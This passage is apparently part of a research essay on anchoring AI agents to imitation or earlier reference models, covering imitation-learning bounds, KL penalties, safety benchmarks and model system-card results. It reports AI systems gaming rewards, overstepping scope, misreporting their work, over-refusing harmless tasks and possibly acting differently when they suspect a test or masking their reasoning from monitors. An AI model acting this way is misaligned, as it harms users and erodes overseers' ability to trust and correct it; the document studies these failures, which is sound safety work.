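On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the order, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets.

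Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones in May, which led to an earlier restriction, corrective measures and a nationwide pause. Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the order was a response to "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count toward an injury-crash rate, even though a car among road workers could easily kill someone. The 82% figure also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. The crash data and the ban therefore cover different roads and different kinds of event, so the data can be accurate and the ban justified.

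A system can have a better average than human drivers and still fail in new ways, even on the roads the average covers. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They could have had another 800, all from some mistake that no human driver makes, and their average would still have been better. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the figures have another weakness, because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing and much of the mileage comes from versions that may behave differently from the current one.

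People drive into closed lanes too, but all the cars in a fleet can share one fault, as copies of a script do. Three cars entered the same closure, and months of corrective work had not removed the problem.

A human reference could help with driving even though people crash more often than automated drivers. People almost never try to pass a line of police cars that is slowing traffic. If they do it in one of every million such encounters, a policy that can make any action at most ten times as likely as the reference does would do it in at most one of every 100,000, however much time it would save. That protection depends on knowing what people would do in these encounters, and a million miles of recorded driving might not include one.

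## Does a model that imitates trusted people stay as harmless as they are?

An imitation model has to fill the gaps in its demonstrators' recordings. Designers usually train one by behavior cloning, described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines. They show the model a recorded situation and adjust it to give a higher probability to the action the person took. Training minimizes

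$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right]$$

where x is a situation, a is the person's action, D is the set of recordings, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. If the model gave the recorded command a probability of 50%, the loss for that step is 0.69. At 1% it is 4.6.

Imitation can teach a model habits that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup. But recordings of trusted people include few mistakes, so the model's own errors can put it in situations it has no examples of, such as a half-deleted project folder.

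### How small errors add up

Suppose a model picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrators reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound for a task of T steps in which each step costs at most 1:

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost, π̂ is the imitation model, and π* is the demonstrators' policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by supposing that a model gets completely lost after its first mistake and does every later step wrong. With ε at one in 1,000, the expected numbers of wrong steps are:

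| Steps in the task | Model recovers at once | Model never recovers | Classic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

For the model that never recovers, making the task ten times as long makes wrong steps about 90 times as common.

In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, the designers run the partly trained model, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, and train again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is about uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can soon recover from the mistake, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

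But no administrator can recover from deleting the only copy of a database. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also requires running a half-trained model that still makes mistakes, so for shell commands it needs a disposable copy of the server.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that use websites. A stronger model acts as the teacher and writes comments on what the agent did. This brings new kinds of error, since the comments may identify the wrong step as the mistake or refer to something that was never on the page.

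### Later corrections to the bound

The quadratic bound is too pessimistic for many agents. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss above. They assume that the demonstrators always act the same way in the same situation, that the same policy applies at every step, and that this policy is among the candidates the model can represent. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is then at most

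$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward for a task, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recordings. If every step has its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If the only thing that matters is whether a serious harm happens during the task, R is 1 and the length drops out completely. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

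This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no method can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. Using one policy at every step is such an assumption, and neural networks usually satisfy it. But Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when demonstrators make different choices in the same situation, as real administrators sometimes do, and every step has its own reward.

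Even under the favorable formula, keeping the added harm below one in 10,000 would take on the order of a million recordings with e¹⁰⁰ candidate policies, which is few for a neural network.

Errors can grow much faster in machines that move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a small training error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator keeps the machine stable. For example, a slight steering error puts a car off course, and an imitator that corrects badly drifts further at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when actions are discrete, as shell commands are. For continuous control, it recommends committing to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that include deliberate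 departures from the usual path.

The assumption that the model can represent its demonstrators exactly also matters. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this assumption fails. The model has one adjustable number. In most runs, the demonstrator's choice at each of H steps is a fair coin flip, but in one run out of H, the demonstrator makes the same choice every time. A model that ignored the rare runs would be nearly right overall. But the logarithmic loss in a rare run adds up over all H steps, so training adjusts the number to fit the rare runs and the model fits the common ones badly, even with more data.

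In this example, the error from ordinary training is the smallest achievable error times a factor proportional to H. A practical algorithm found by Jiang and colleagues reduces the worst-case factor to about √H. They also proved that, if a standard conjecture about computation holds, no efficient method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general. Their results are for simple models with two choices per step, but no real model represents people exactly either.

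### Why a close copy can be a poor anchor

All these bounds compare the model with the people it copies. An anchored agent adds a second gap because it stays close to the model rather than to the people. Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example to show that the agent can be far from the people even when it is close to the model and the model is close to the people.

Suppose trusted administrators never wipe the backups, and the imitation model wipes them once in 10,000 runs but otherwise acts as they do. The KL divergence from the administrators to the model is −ln(0.9999), or about 0.0001 nats, so the model is an excellent copy by this measure. If an agent behaves exactly like the model, the KL divergence from the agent to the model is zero. But the KL divergence from the agent to the administrators is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what they never do. It stays infinite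 however rarely the model wipes the backups, as long as it sometimes does, even though the first divergence gets closer to zero.

The problem comes from the direction in which training measures the difference between the model and the people it imitates. Training penalizes the model heavily for giving low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do, and safety depends on avoiding the second error. In the example, by the formula for a known reference, an agent allowed to diverge from the model by 2 nats could wipe the backups in 28% of its runs, whereas an agent allowed to diverge from the administrators themselves by 2 nats could never do so.

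### What an open-minded imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal model could not reduce the stray probability to zero. They prove this for Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that no real computer can run exactly. It treats every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrators. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler programs count for more at first. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the recordings. The imitator's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

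Now let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the server's disk holding more than 10 terabytes for the first time. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the administrators so far.
2. Write a variant that does the same until E happens and then follows a policy with a nearly maximal score.
3. The change adds at most Δ bits, so the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
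4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recording can favor one over the other.
5. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on variants that now pursue the score.

An agent that switches to the high-scoring policy at that moment stays close to the imitator. This is Theorem 1, with the bound that follows from the proof:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big)$$

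K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object, U is the agent's score, v is a target just below the best possible score, ξ(x) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The published statement divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the bound about twice as loose.) In words, after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy scores almost as high as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator, however careful the demonstrators were.

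The theorem is about scores. To conclude that the agent could cause harm, Cohen and colleagues also assume that nearly maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because a capable agent could get them by taking control of its own reward.

How much this matters depends on how long the agent runs. If the switch takes 1,000 bits of code, which is 125 characters of plain text, the bound is 693 nats. A limit of 2 nats on a 20-step cleanup is far below that, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the bound doesn't grow with the time the agent spends on its new policy. An agent allowed 0.1 nats per step would have a total allowance of 693 nats after 6,930 steps, and it could leave that allowance unused by imitating people until a suitable event occurred.

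More recordings raise the safe limit very slowly. As they accumulate, the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Suppose, for example, that the event is the agent's step count reaching the next power of ten. Writing 10¹² takes only about two bits more than writing 10³, since only the exponent changes. A billion times as much experience therefore raises the safe limit by about 1.4 nats.

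Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions with the highest possible score become more likely, even if the reference perfectly copies trusted people who would never take them.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

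Real language models aren't Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They used the base version, trained only to predict text. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A second program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation stopped at 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

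The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting, because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. They then built a network that capped the total KL divergence from the base model over a whole conversation, at 10 nats for some agents and 20 for others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into 256 tokens, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in a few more. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model itself predicted silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same pattern but couldn't keep it up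 throughout.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with less optimization:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

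Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total divergence budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is small, which is why they recommend watching the total.

The experiment confirms that an optimizer can push an imitation model into a simple, unhelpful pattern with only a small one-time penalty. It doesn't confirm the theorem, whose proof requires the behavior to be simple because it scores well. Silence is simple, but nothing suggests that this is the reason. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and a silent teacher does no serious harm.

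Cohen and colleagues also didn't measure how far the agent was from real people. They reason that a 10-nat budget corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data. They ran seven agents and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others, so the results describe agents that optimized successfully.

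A commenter in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expects a similar weakness in ordinary training. The commenter thinks the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write pages of fluent prose that lead step by step to cheating. In another thread about Cohen and colleagues' paper, someone compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong, and suggests checking that an agent's behavior looks normal in a high-level summary as well as token by token.

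### Taking the lowest probability and asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

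Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar folder, and three models of the administrator are still plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the contents | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Move the folder to another disk | 30% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Delete the folder | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the administrator | | | | 15% |

If the models have equal weight, an ordinary imitator averages them and deletes the folder 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never deletes it, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the administrator deleting it.

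A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it, so a smaller α admits more models. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any agent within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator and cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do.

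If the imitator stops when it would have asked the demonstrator, and stopping is safe, its harm rate is at most the demonstrator's rate h, because no sequence of actions is more likely than under the demonstrator. If it asks and then continues, an action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where θ is the chance of asking at that step, because the demonstrator may choose an action that the imitator was already likely to take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a separate limit for long lifetimes, but it tightens far too slowly to be useful when the harm rate is one in a million.

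The price is usefulness. If the imitator had a 15% chance of asking at each of 20 steps, it would finish only 3.9% of its tasks without help. At 1% per step, it would finish 82%. Questions do become rarer with experience, since the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. This is finite but can be enormous. With 50 commands, w at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, the formula gives about 10²¹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any server will exist.

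In practice it may ask far less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an assistant who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of how the assistant chooses, and it asked about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps. Only about three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4% of those. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the set of models included the true one, and each client's taste was described by just four probabilities.

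For a real administrator, nobody can guarantee that the set contains an exactly correct program, and searching all plausible programs is not feasible. Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

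*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that runs on existing models. It draws an output from one of k models at random, then looks at the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of those probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are.

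With s and R both set to 1, this method produces exactly the "lowest" column in the table and gives no answer 15% of the time. With three rounds, it would give no answer only 0.3% of the time, but the risk could be up to three times that of the safest model.

The method is harder to use on long outputs. If models overlap by 85% at each of 20 steps, their overlap on the whole run could be as low as 3.9%. The method would then need 76 rounds to answer 95% of the time, and the risk could rise 76-fold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their experiments use artificial distributions and image generation.

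*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies similar pessimism to uncertainty about the environment. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the data within an error band, and starts from a policy meant to be safe under the worst of them. This suits a robot whose designers know what they want it to do but aren't sure how the floor will affect its movement.

A more basic objection is that an agent anchored to imitation can't do much that its demonstrators couldn't. One commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues writes that the plan works "right up until you want to use an AI" for something the demonstrators couldn't do. Another replies that anyone who can tell whether a reward still makes sense in a new situation can probably also tell what normal behavior would be in that situation. A third disagrees, since people can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to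 predict the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues largely concede the original objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that an unrestricted agent could achieve.

### References that are too sure of themselves

Learned references can also fail by ruling out too much. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network trained on recordings. For each situation, the network predicts an average action and a variance, which measures how much the action might differ from that average. In situations unlike those in the recordings, the variance shrank toward zero, when it should have been large to reflect the greater uncertainty.

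If the agent and the reference have the same variance σ² and their average actions differ by δ, the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 nats when the variance is 1, and 125 nats when the variance is 0.001. The penalty for departing from the reference is therefore huge where the reference is least reliable, and the agent has to copy poor actions there. When Rudner and colleagues lowered the variance of a fairly good reference by hand, the penalties grew very large and learning slowed or collapsed.

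Simple repairs did not work. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite but still pulls the agent toward bad actions. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, agents succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variance came from a group of networks or another common method of estimating uncertainty. This casts doubt on using a group of networks as the set of plausible demonstrators, since the networks may make similar predictions even when none of them was trained on relevant data.

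Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recordings. With the same average actions, the success rate on the door task rose to nearly 100%. On a simulated running robot, one demonstration worked as well as 15. Each round of training took about 47 seconds, against 12 for the network with 15,000 data points. The computation needed to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of points.

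This remedy, a Gaussian process reference, treats uncertainty in the opposite way from the pessimistic imitator. It gives an agent the most freedom in unfamiliar situations, which encourages it to explore. Exploring does no damage in a simulator, but on the shared server the agent would have that freedom as soon as it reached an unfamiliar folder, where the pessimistic imitator would be most likely to ask.

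## Can an earlier AI model serve as the reference?

Most developers of language models anchor a new model to one they already have, rather than building a reference from recordings of trusted people. They train a model in stages and usually save a copy at each stage, so they have several candidate references, which behave very differently as agents.

A purely predictive model has learned only to continue text. It is a kind of imitation model of everyone whose writing was in its training data, including careless administrators and people who post destructive commands as a joke. It may not attempt the job at all. If a user asks it to free some disk space, it might continue with a second request, because a list of requests is ordinary text. It therefore has a low success rate as an agent, and it assigns some probability to almost any action, including destructive ones.

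An instruction-trained model is the same network after further training on examples of well-handled requests, and usually on ratings of its own answers. It attempts the job, so p is much higher. But its developers have already optimized it for a score, so it no longer just predicts what people would do.

The last released version has usually had another round of training on tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug until the tests pass. Of the earlier models, it succeeds most often, and its developers know the most about how it behaves in ordinary use. It has also been optimized the most, so it may behave the least like a human.

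### Why developers use models they already have

One reason to use an earlier model as the reference is that it can immediately compute the probability of everything the new model writes. A KL penalty requires these probabilities, and an administrator can't supply them. Training also usually starts from a copy of the reference, so the divergence starts at zero and the new model keeps the old one's skills.

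A better reason to use an earlier model is that developers can gather more evidence about its behavior. Showing that a person's harm rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 35 years of recordings, while a developer can run a saved model on tens of thousands of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. A released model also leaves logs of real work, including work on unusual servers that nobody would think to include in a test.

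Those records describe the old model, and they say less about each successor if developers keep moving the anchor. Suppose each new release is a quantilized version of the one before. The factors multiply, so after k releases

$$h_k\;\le\;\frac{h_0}{q^k}$$

KL limits are much worse. The table below starts from a model that does harm once in 10,000 runs and applies the two-group formula repeatedly, using the worst case for each release as the starting point for the next.

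| Release | Highest harm rate, 0.1 nats from the previous release | Highest harm rate, quantilizer with the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.011% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.013% |
| 4 | 49% | 0.015% |

If all four releases had stayed within 0.1 nats of the original model, the limit would still be 2.3%. With a single step of 0.4 nats, it would be 7%. KL divergences don't add up like ordinary distances, so several short steps can end much further from the start than their sum. In the table's worst case, the fourth release is 3.8 nats from the original.

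Developers test each release and would notice a model that wiped disks half the time, but they could easily miss smaller changes. Suppose three releases in a row each make a harm ten times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in 1,000. If developers tested each release with 3,000 runs, they would probably not see the harm in the first two.

The earlier model's faults can also survive in the new one. If the score doesn't reflect a fault, training won't push the new model to drop it, even though the KL penalty does little to preserve a rare fault. Dropping a fault that appears in a fraction h of runs adds only −ln(1 − h) nats of KL divergence, or about 0.0001 nats for one in 10,000. A new model that learns from the old one's answers will copy its faults too.

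### Benchmarks that score safety and usefulness together

To compare these models as references, developers need both p and h, preferably from the same tasks. *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. The best agent, Claude 3 Opus, behaved safely in 59.8% of cases, and the average was 38.5%.

Those models are now old, and the cases were designed to provoke mistakes, so the scores aren't harm rates for ordinary work. The gap between text and action is more informative. On average, the agents were safe in 68.4% of cases that required only a written answer, but in only 30.4% of cases that gave them an environment to act in. Training that made the models' text fairly harmless had carried over poorly to their actions.

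Zhang and colleagues also separated the tasks that an agent could complete safely from those it couldn't. The safest agents were about as helpful as the least safe ones on the first group, but much less helpful on the second. This selective caution improves the ratio h/p.

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its tasks on simulated Android phones. In one example, a user asks the agent to share a photo by Bluetooth. The photo is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk version. A good agent sends the harmless photo, but refuses to send the credit card photo or asks permission first. The benchmark has 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk everyday tasks like these.

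| Agent | Low-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks where it didn't refuse or ask | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 69% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 33% | 11 |

Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, completed almost none of the harmless tasks and refused 73% of them, although it looks the safest in the third column. Multiplying the last column by the share of ordinary jobs that are high-risk gives a limit on h/p. If that share is one in 1,000, the limit is about 8 in 10,000 for GPT-4o and about 1 in 100 for Phi-4.

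These are upper limits, because an agent may attempt a harmful task and fail. GPT-4o completed 60% of the high-risk tasks, so it failed at some of those it didn't refuse. Phi-4 probably failed at most of them, which would make its true ratio much lower than 11, but only because it is incompetent. An agent anchored to Phi-4 would have to become far more competent to be useful, and it could become more competent at the harmful tasks too.

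GPT-5 had the best balance of the ten models in the main comparison. No agent refused or asked in more than 70% of the high-risk tasks.

Instructions can change these results a lot. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down possible safety problems before planning each action, its refusals on high-risk tasks rose from 6% to 36%, while its success on low-risk tasks fell only from 84% to 82%. So the reference policy includes the model's instructions and harness as well as the model itself.

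GPT-4o could have done even better. When Lee and colleagues showed it the risky content by itself and asked about it, it detected the risk in 92% of cases, but as an agent it handled only 36% of the same risks properly.

### How a failed task can look safe

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of three unnamed agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees or handling a refund. The danger was that, even with no attacker involved, an agent would pass on passwords, customers' details or internal notes while doing its job.

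An AI judge scored every run on two separate lists of yes-or-no criteria, one for correctness and one for safe handling of data. The separation matters because an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step.

The judge didn't always apply this rule well. One agent had to summarize a set of software issues and remove any secrets from them. It read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The judge counted this as safe and even praised it as a protective measure. But a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested whether the agent could remove secrets.

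The size of the problem varies. In one group of results, an agent met 80% of the safety criteria that applied, but 19% of all the criteria did not apply. Its score would be 84% if those were all counted as met and 65% if they were all counted as failed. For a null policy, every criterion of this kind would be marked as not applicable.

The opposite also happened. In the Singapore institute's runs of a task about a late laptop delivery, two agents met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety rule in every run. The simulated customer kept pressing for suppliers' names and prices, which the agents were not allowed to reveal.

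The published counts also show how often successful runs were unsafe. This matters for anchoring because a program that selects runs by task success keeps the successful ones even if they were unsafe. The table uses the Singapore institute's runs, and "unsafe" means that the agent broke at least one safety criterion.

| Tasks designed by | Agent | Fully correct runs | Unsafe, all runs | Unsafe, fully correct runs |
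|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38% | 48% | 57% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | C | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| South Korea | A | 71% | 54% | 70% |
| South Korea | B | 75% | 40% | 51% |
| South Korea | C | 65% | 63% | 71% |

In every row with any unsafe runs, correct runs were unsafe more often than average. This is partly due to differences between tasks, since the laptop task was easy to finish but hard to finish safely. Selecting among runs of a single task might therefore change the unsafe rate less than the table suggests. Still, the results don't support the idea that selecting correct runs also selects safer ones.

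Agent B had no unsafe runs in 60 on the Singapore tasks, but this is weak evidence of a low h. The true rate could still be as high as 5%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 60 runs are ten repetitions of six tasks. The same agent was unsafe in 40% of its runs on the Korean tasks, so a harm rate measured on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

Results also depended on how each institute built the test. On the Singapore tasks, Agent B was fully correct in 58% of runs in one institute's version and 35% in the other's.

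### One developer's successive releases

The harm rate can change between releases of OpenAI's models. According to notes titled *GPT-5.5* (2026), that model's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90, which still left plenty of room for accidents. But OpenAI found that the next family, GPT-5.6, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, although it rarely did so.

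GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and plenty of chances for mistakes, though every task could be done safely:

| Share of runs with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
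| Any misaligned outcome, with a rule to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, with a rule to ask first | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule in the last two rows specified when the model should get the user's approval, and OpenAI includes it by default. It more than halved Sol's bad outcomes but helped Astra only slightly. The zeros are hard to interpret without the number of runs.

The larger comparison, which covers 54,218 tasks, is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the last turn while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the severity of any misbehavior in each result. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. Sol received 73 flags at this level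 and Astra received 34, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For p, the closest match is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on the command line, for which The Next Web (2026) gives both models' scores. Together the figures allow a rough estimate:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, p | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Severity-3 flags per 10,000 tasks, as h | 13.5 | 6.3 |
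| h/p | 3.6 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

Astra's harm rate is about half of Sol's, and its ratio is less than a third of Sol's because Astra also succeeds more often. If people wanted near-certain success with at most one serious harm in 10,000 tasks, Astra's harm rate would still be about 11 times too high.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The two numbers come from different tasks, and the Terminal-Bench tasks are probably harder than a normal day's work. Many flags concern behavior that did no permanent damage. In one case, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret token and used it to read messages. But the simulation covered only the last turn of each task, so the risk over a whole task may be higher.

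OpenAI also reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's own paper reported a completion rate of only 20.6% for the best agent in mid-2026, so OpenAI's scores may include credit for partly finished tasks. If they do, they are a poor estimate of p.

A more basic concern is that Astra may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. In the coding simulation, its written reasoning showed such a suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra had no flags in those tasks, its rate in the rest would be 6.9 flags per 10,000 tasks, slightly above the overall rate of 6.3.

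But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of suspicion in up to 50.6% of its samples, and at that level the same correction would double the rate. Neither figure includes suspicions that Astra didn't write down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Transformer raises the same concern about OpenAI's alignment tests generally.

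Averages over ordinary coding tasks can also hide much higher rates on unusual tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, including by attacking suppliers of open-source software. With an explicit ban, it went outside the scope in 2 of 500.

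Sol also reported its work less accurately than Astra. In one of OpenAI's tests, the search tool was unavailable for a task that would normally need it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention this in its final message about ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have checked something, Sol made such reports about four times as often.

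A missing or false report does no damage by itself, but it makes both p and h harder to measure. If an agent can't find last night's backup and says only that the disk is clean, the administrator will record a success and won't know that the server is unprotected. Baek and colleagues saw a similar mistake in their tests, where an agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached when it wasn't.

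In these releases, the newer model was sometimes safer and sometimes not, so a developer has to measure each candidate again before using it as a reference.

### Which stage of training to use

The same question arises within a single training run, because developers save copies of a model during training. OpenAI tracked how often Astra discussed, in its written reasoning, how it would be graded or monitored. The frequency rose slightly during training, by amounts that varied with the dataset, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

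A model can reason about a grader without pursuing a higher score at the user's expense, and the increase doesn't give us a value for h. But if a late copy did pursue the score this way more often than an early one, it would be a worse anchor, because it would give more probability to behavior the anchor should make rare. On the disk task, that behavior would be whatever makes the reported free space look best.

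Later stages may also be harder to measure. OpenAI reports that Astra became better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Developers rely on that reasoning to find faults, so the figure for h may become less reliable as p improves.

The earliest copy is not necessarily the best reference, because a purely predictive model completes so few cleanups that the h ≤ pH rule would require an extremely low harm rate. Between two copies, the one with the lower h/p, the ratio of harm rate to success rate, is the better reference. For example, if an early copy succeeds in 20% of runs and a late one in 60%, the early copy is better if it does harm less than a third as often.

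A developer could check this by running several saved copies of the model on the same tasks and counting successes and harms. In some tasks, raising the score should conflict with the user's interests, because a copy saved late in training that acts to raise its score could look excellent on all the others.

### A fallback to an older model

Some tools also use older models as a fallback. They switch to one automatically when a task looks sensitive, on the assumption that it is the safer choice. In August 2026, such a switch came shortly before a serious accident. Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, gives the developer's own account:

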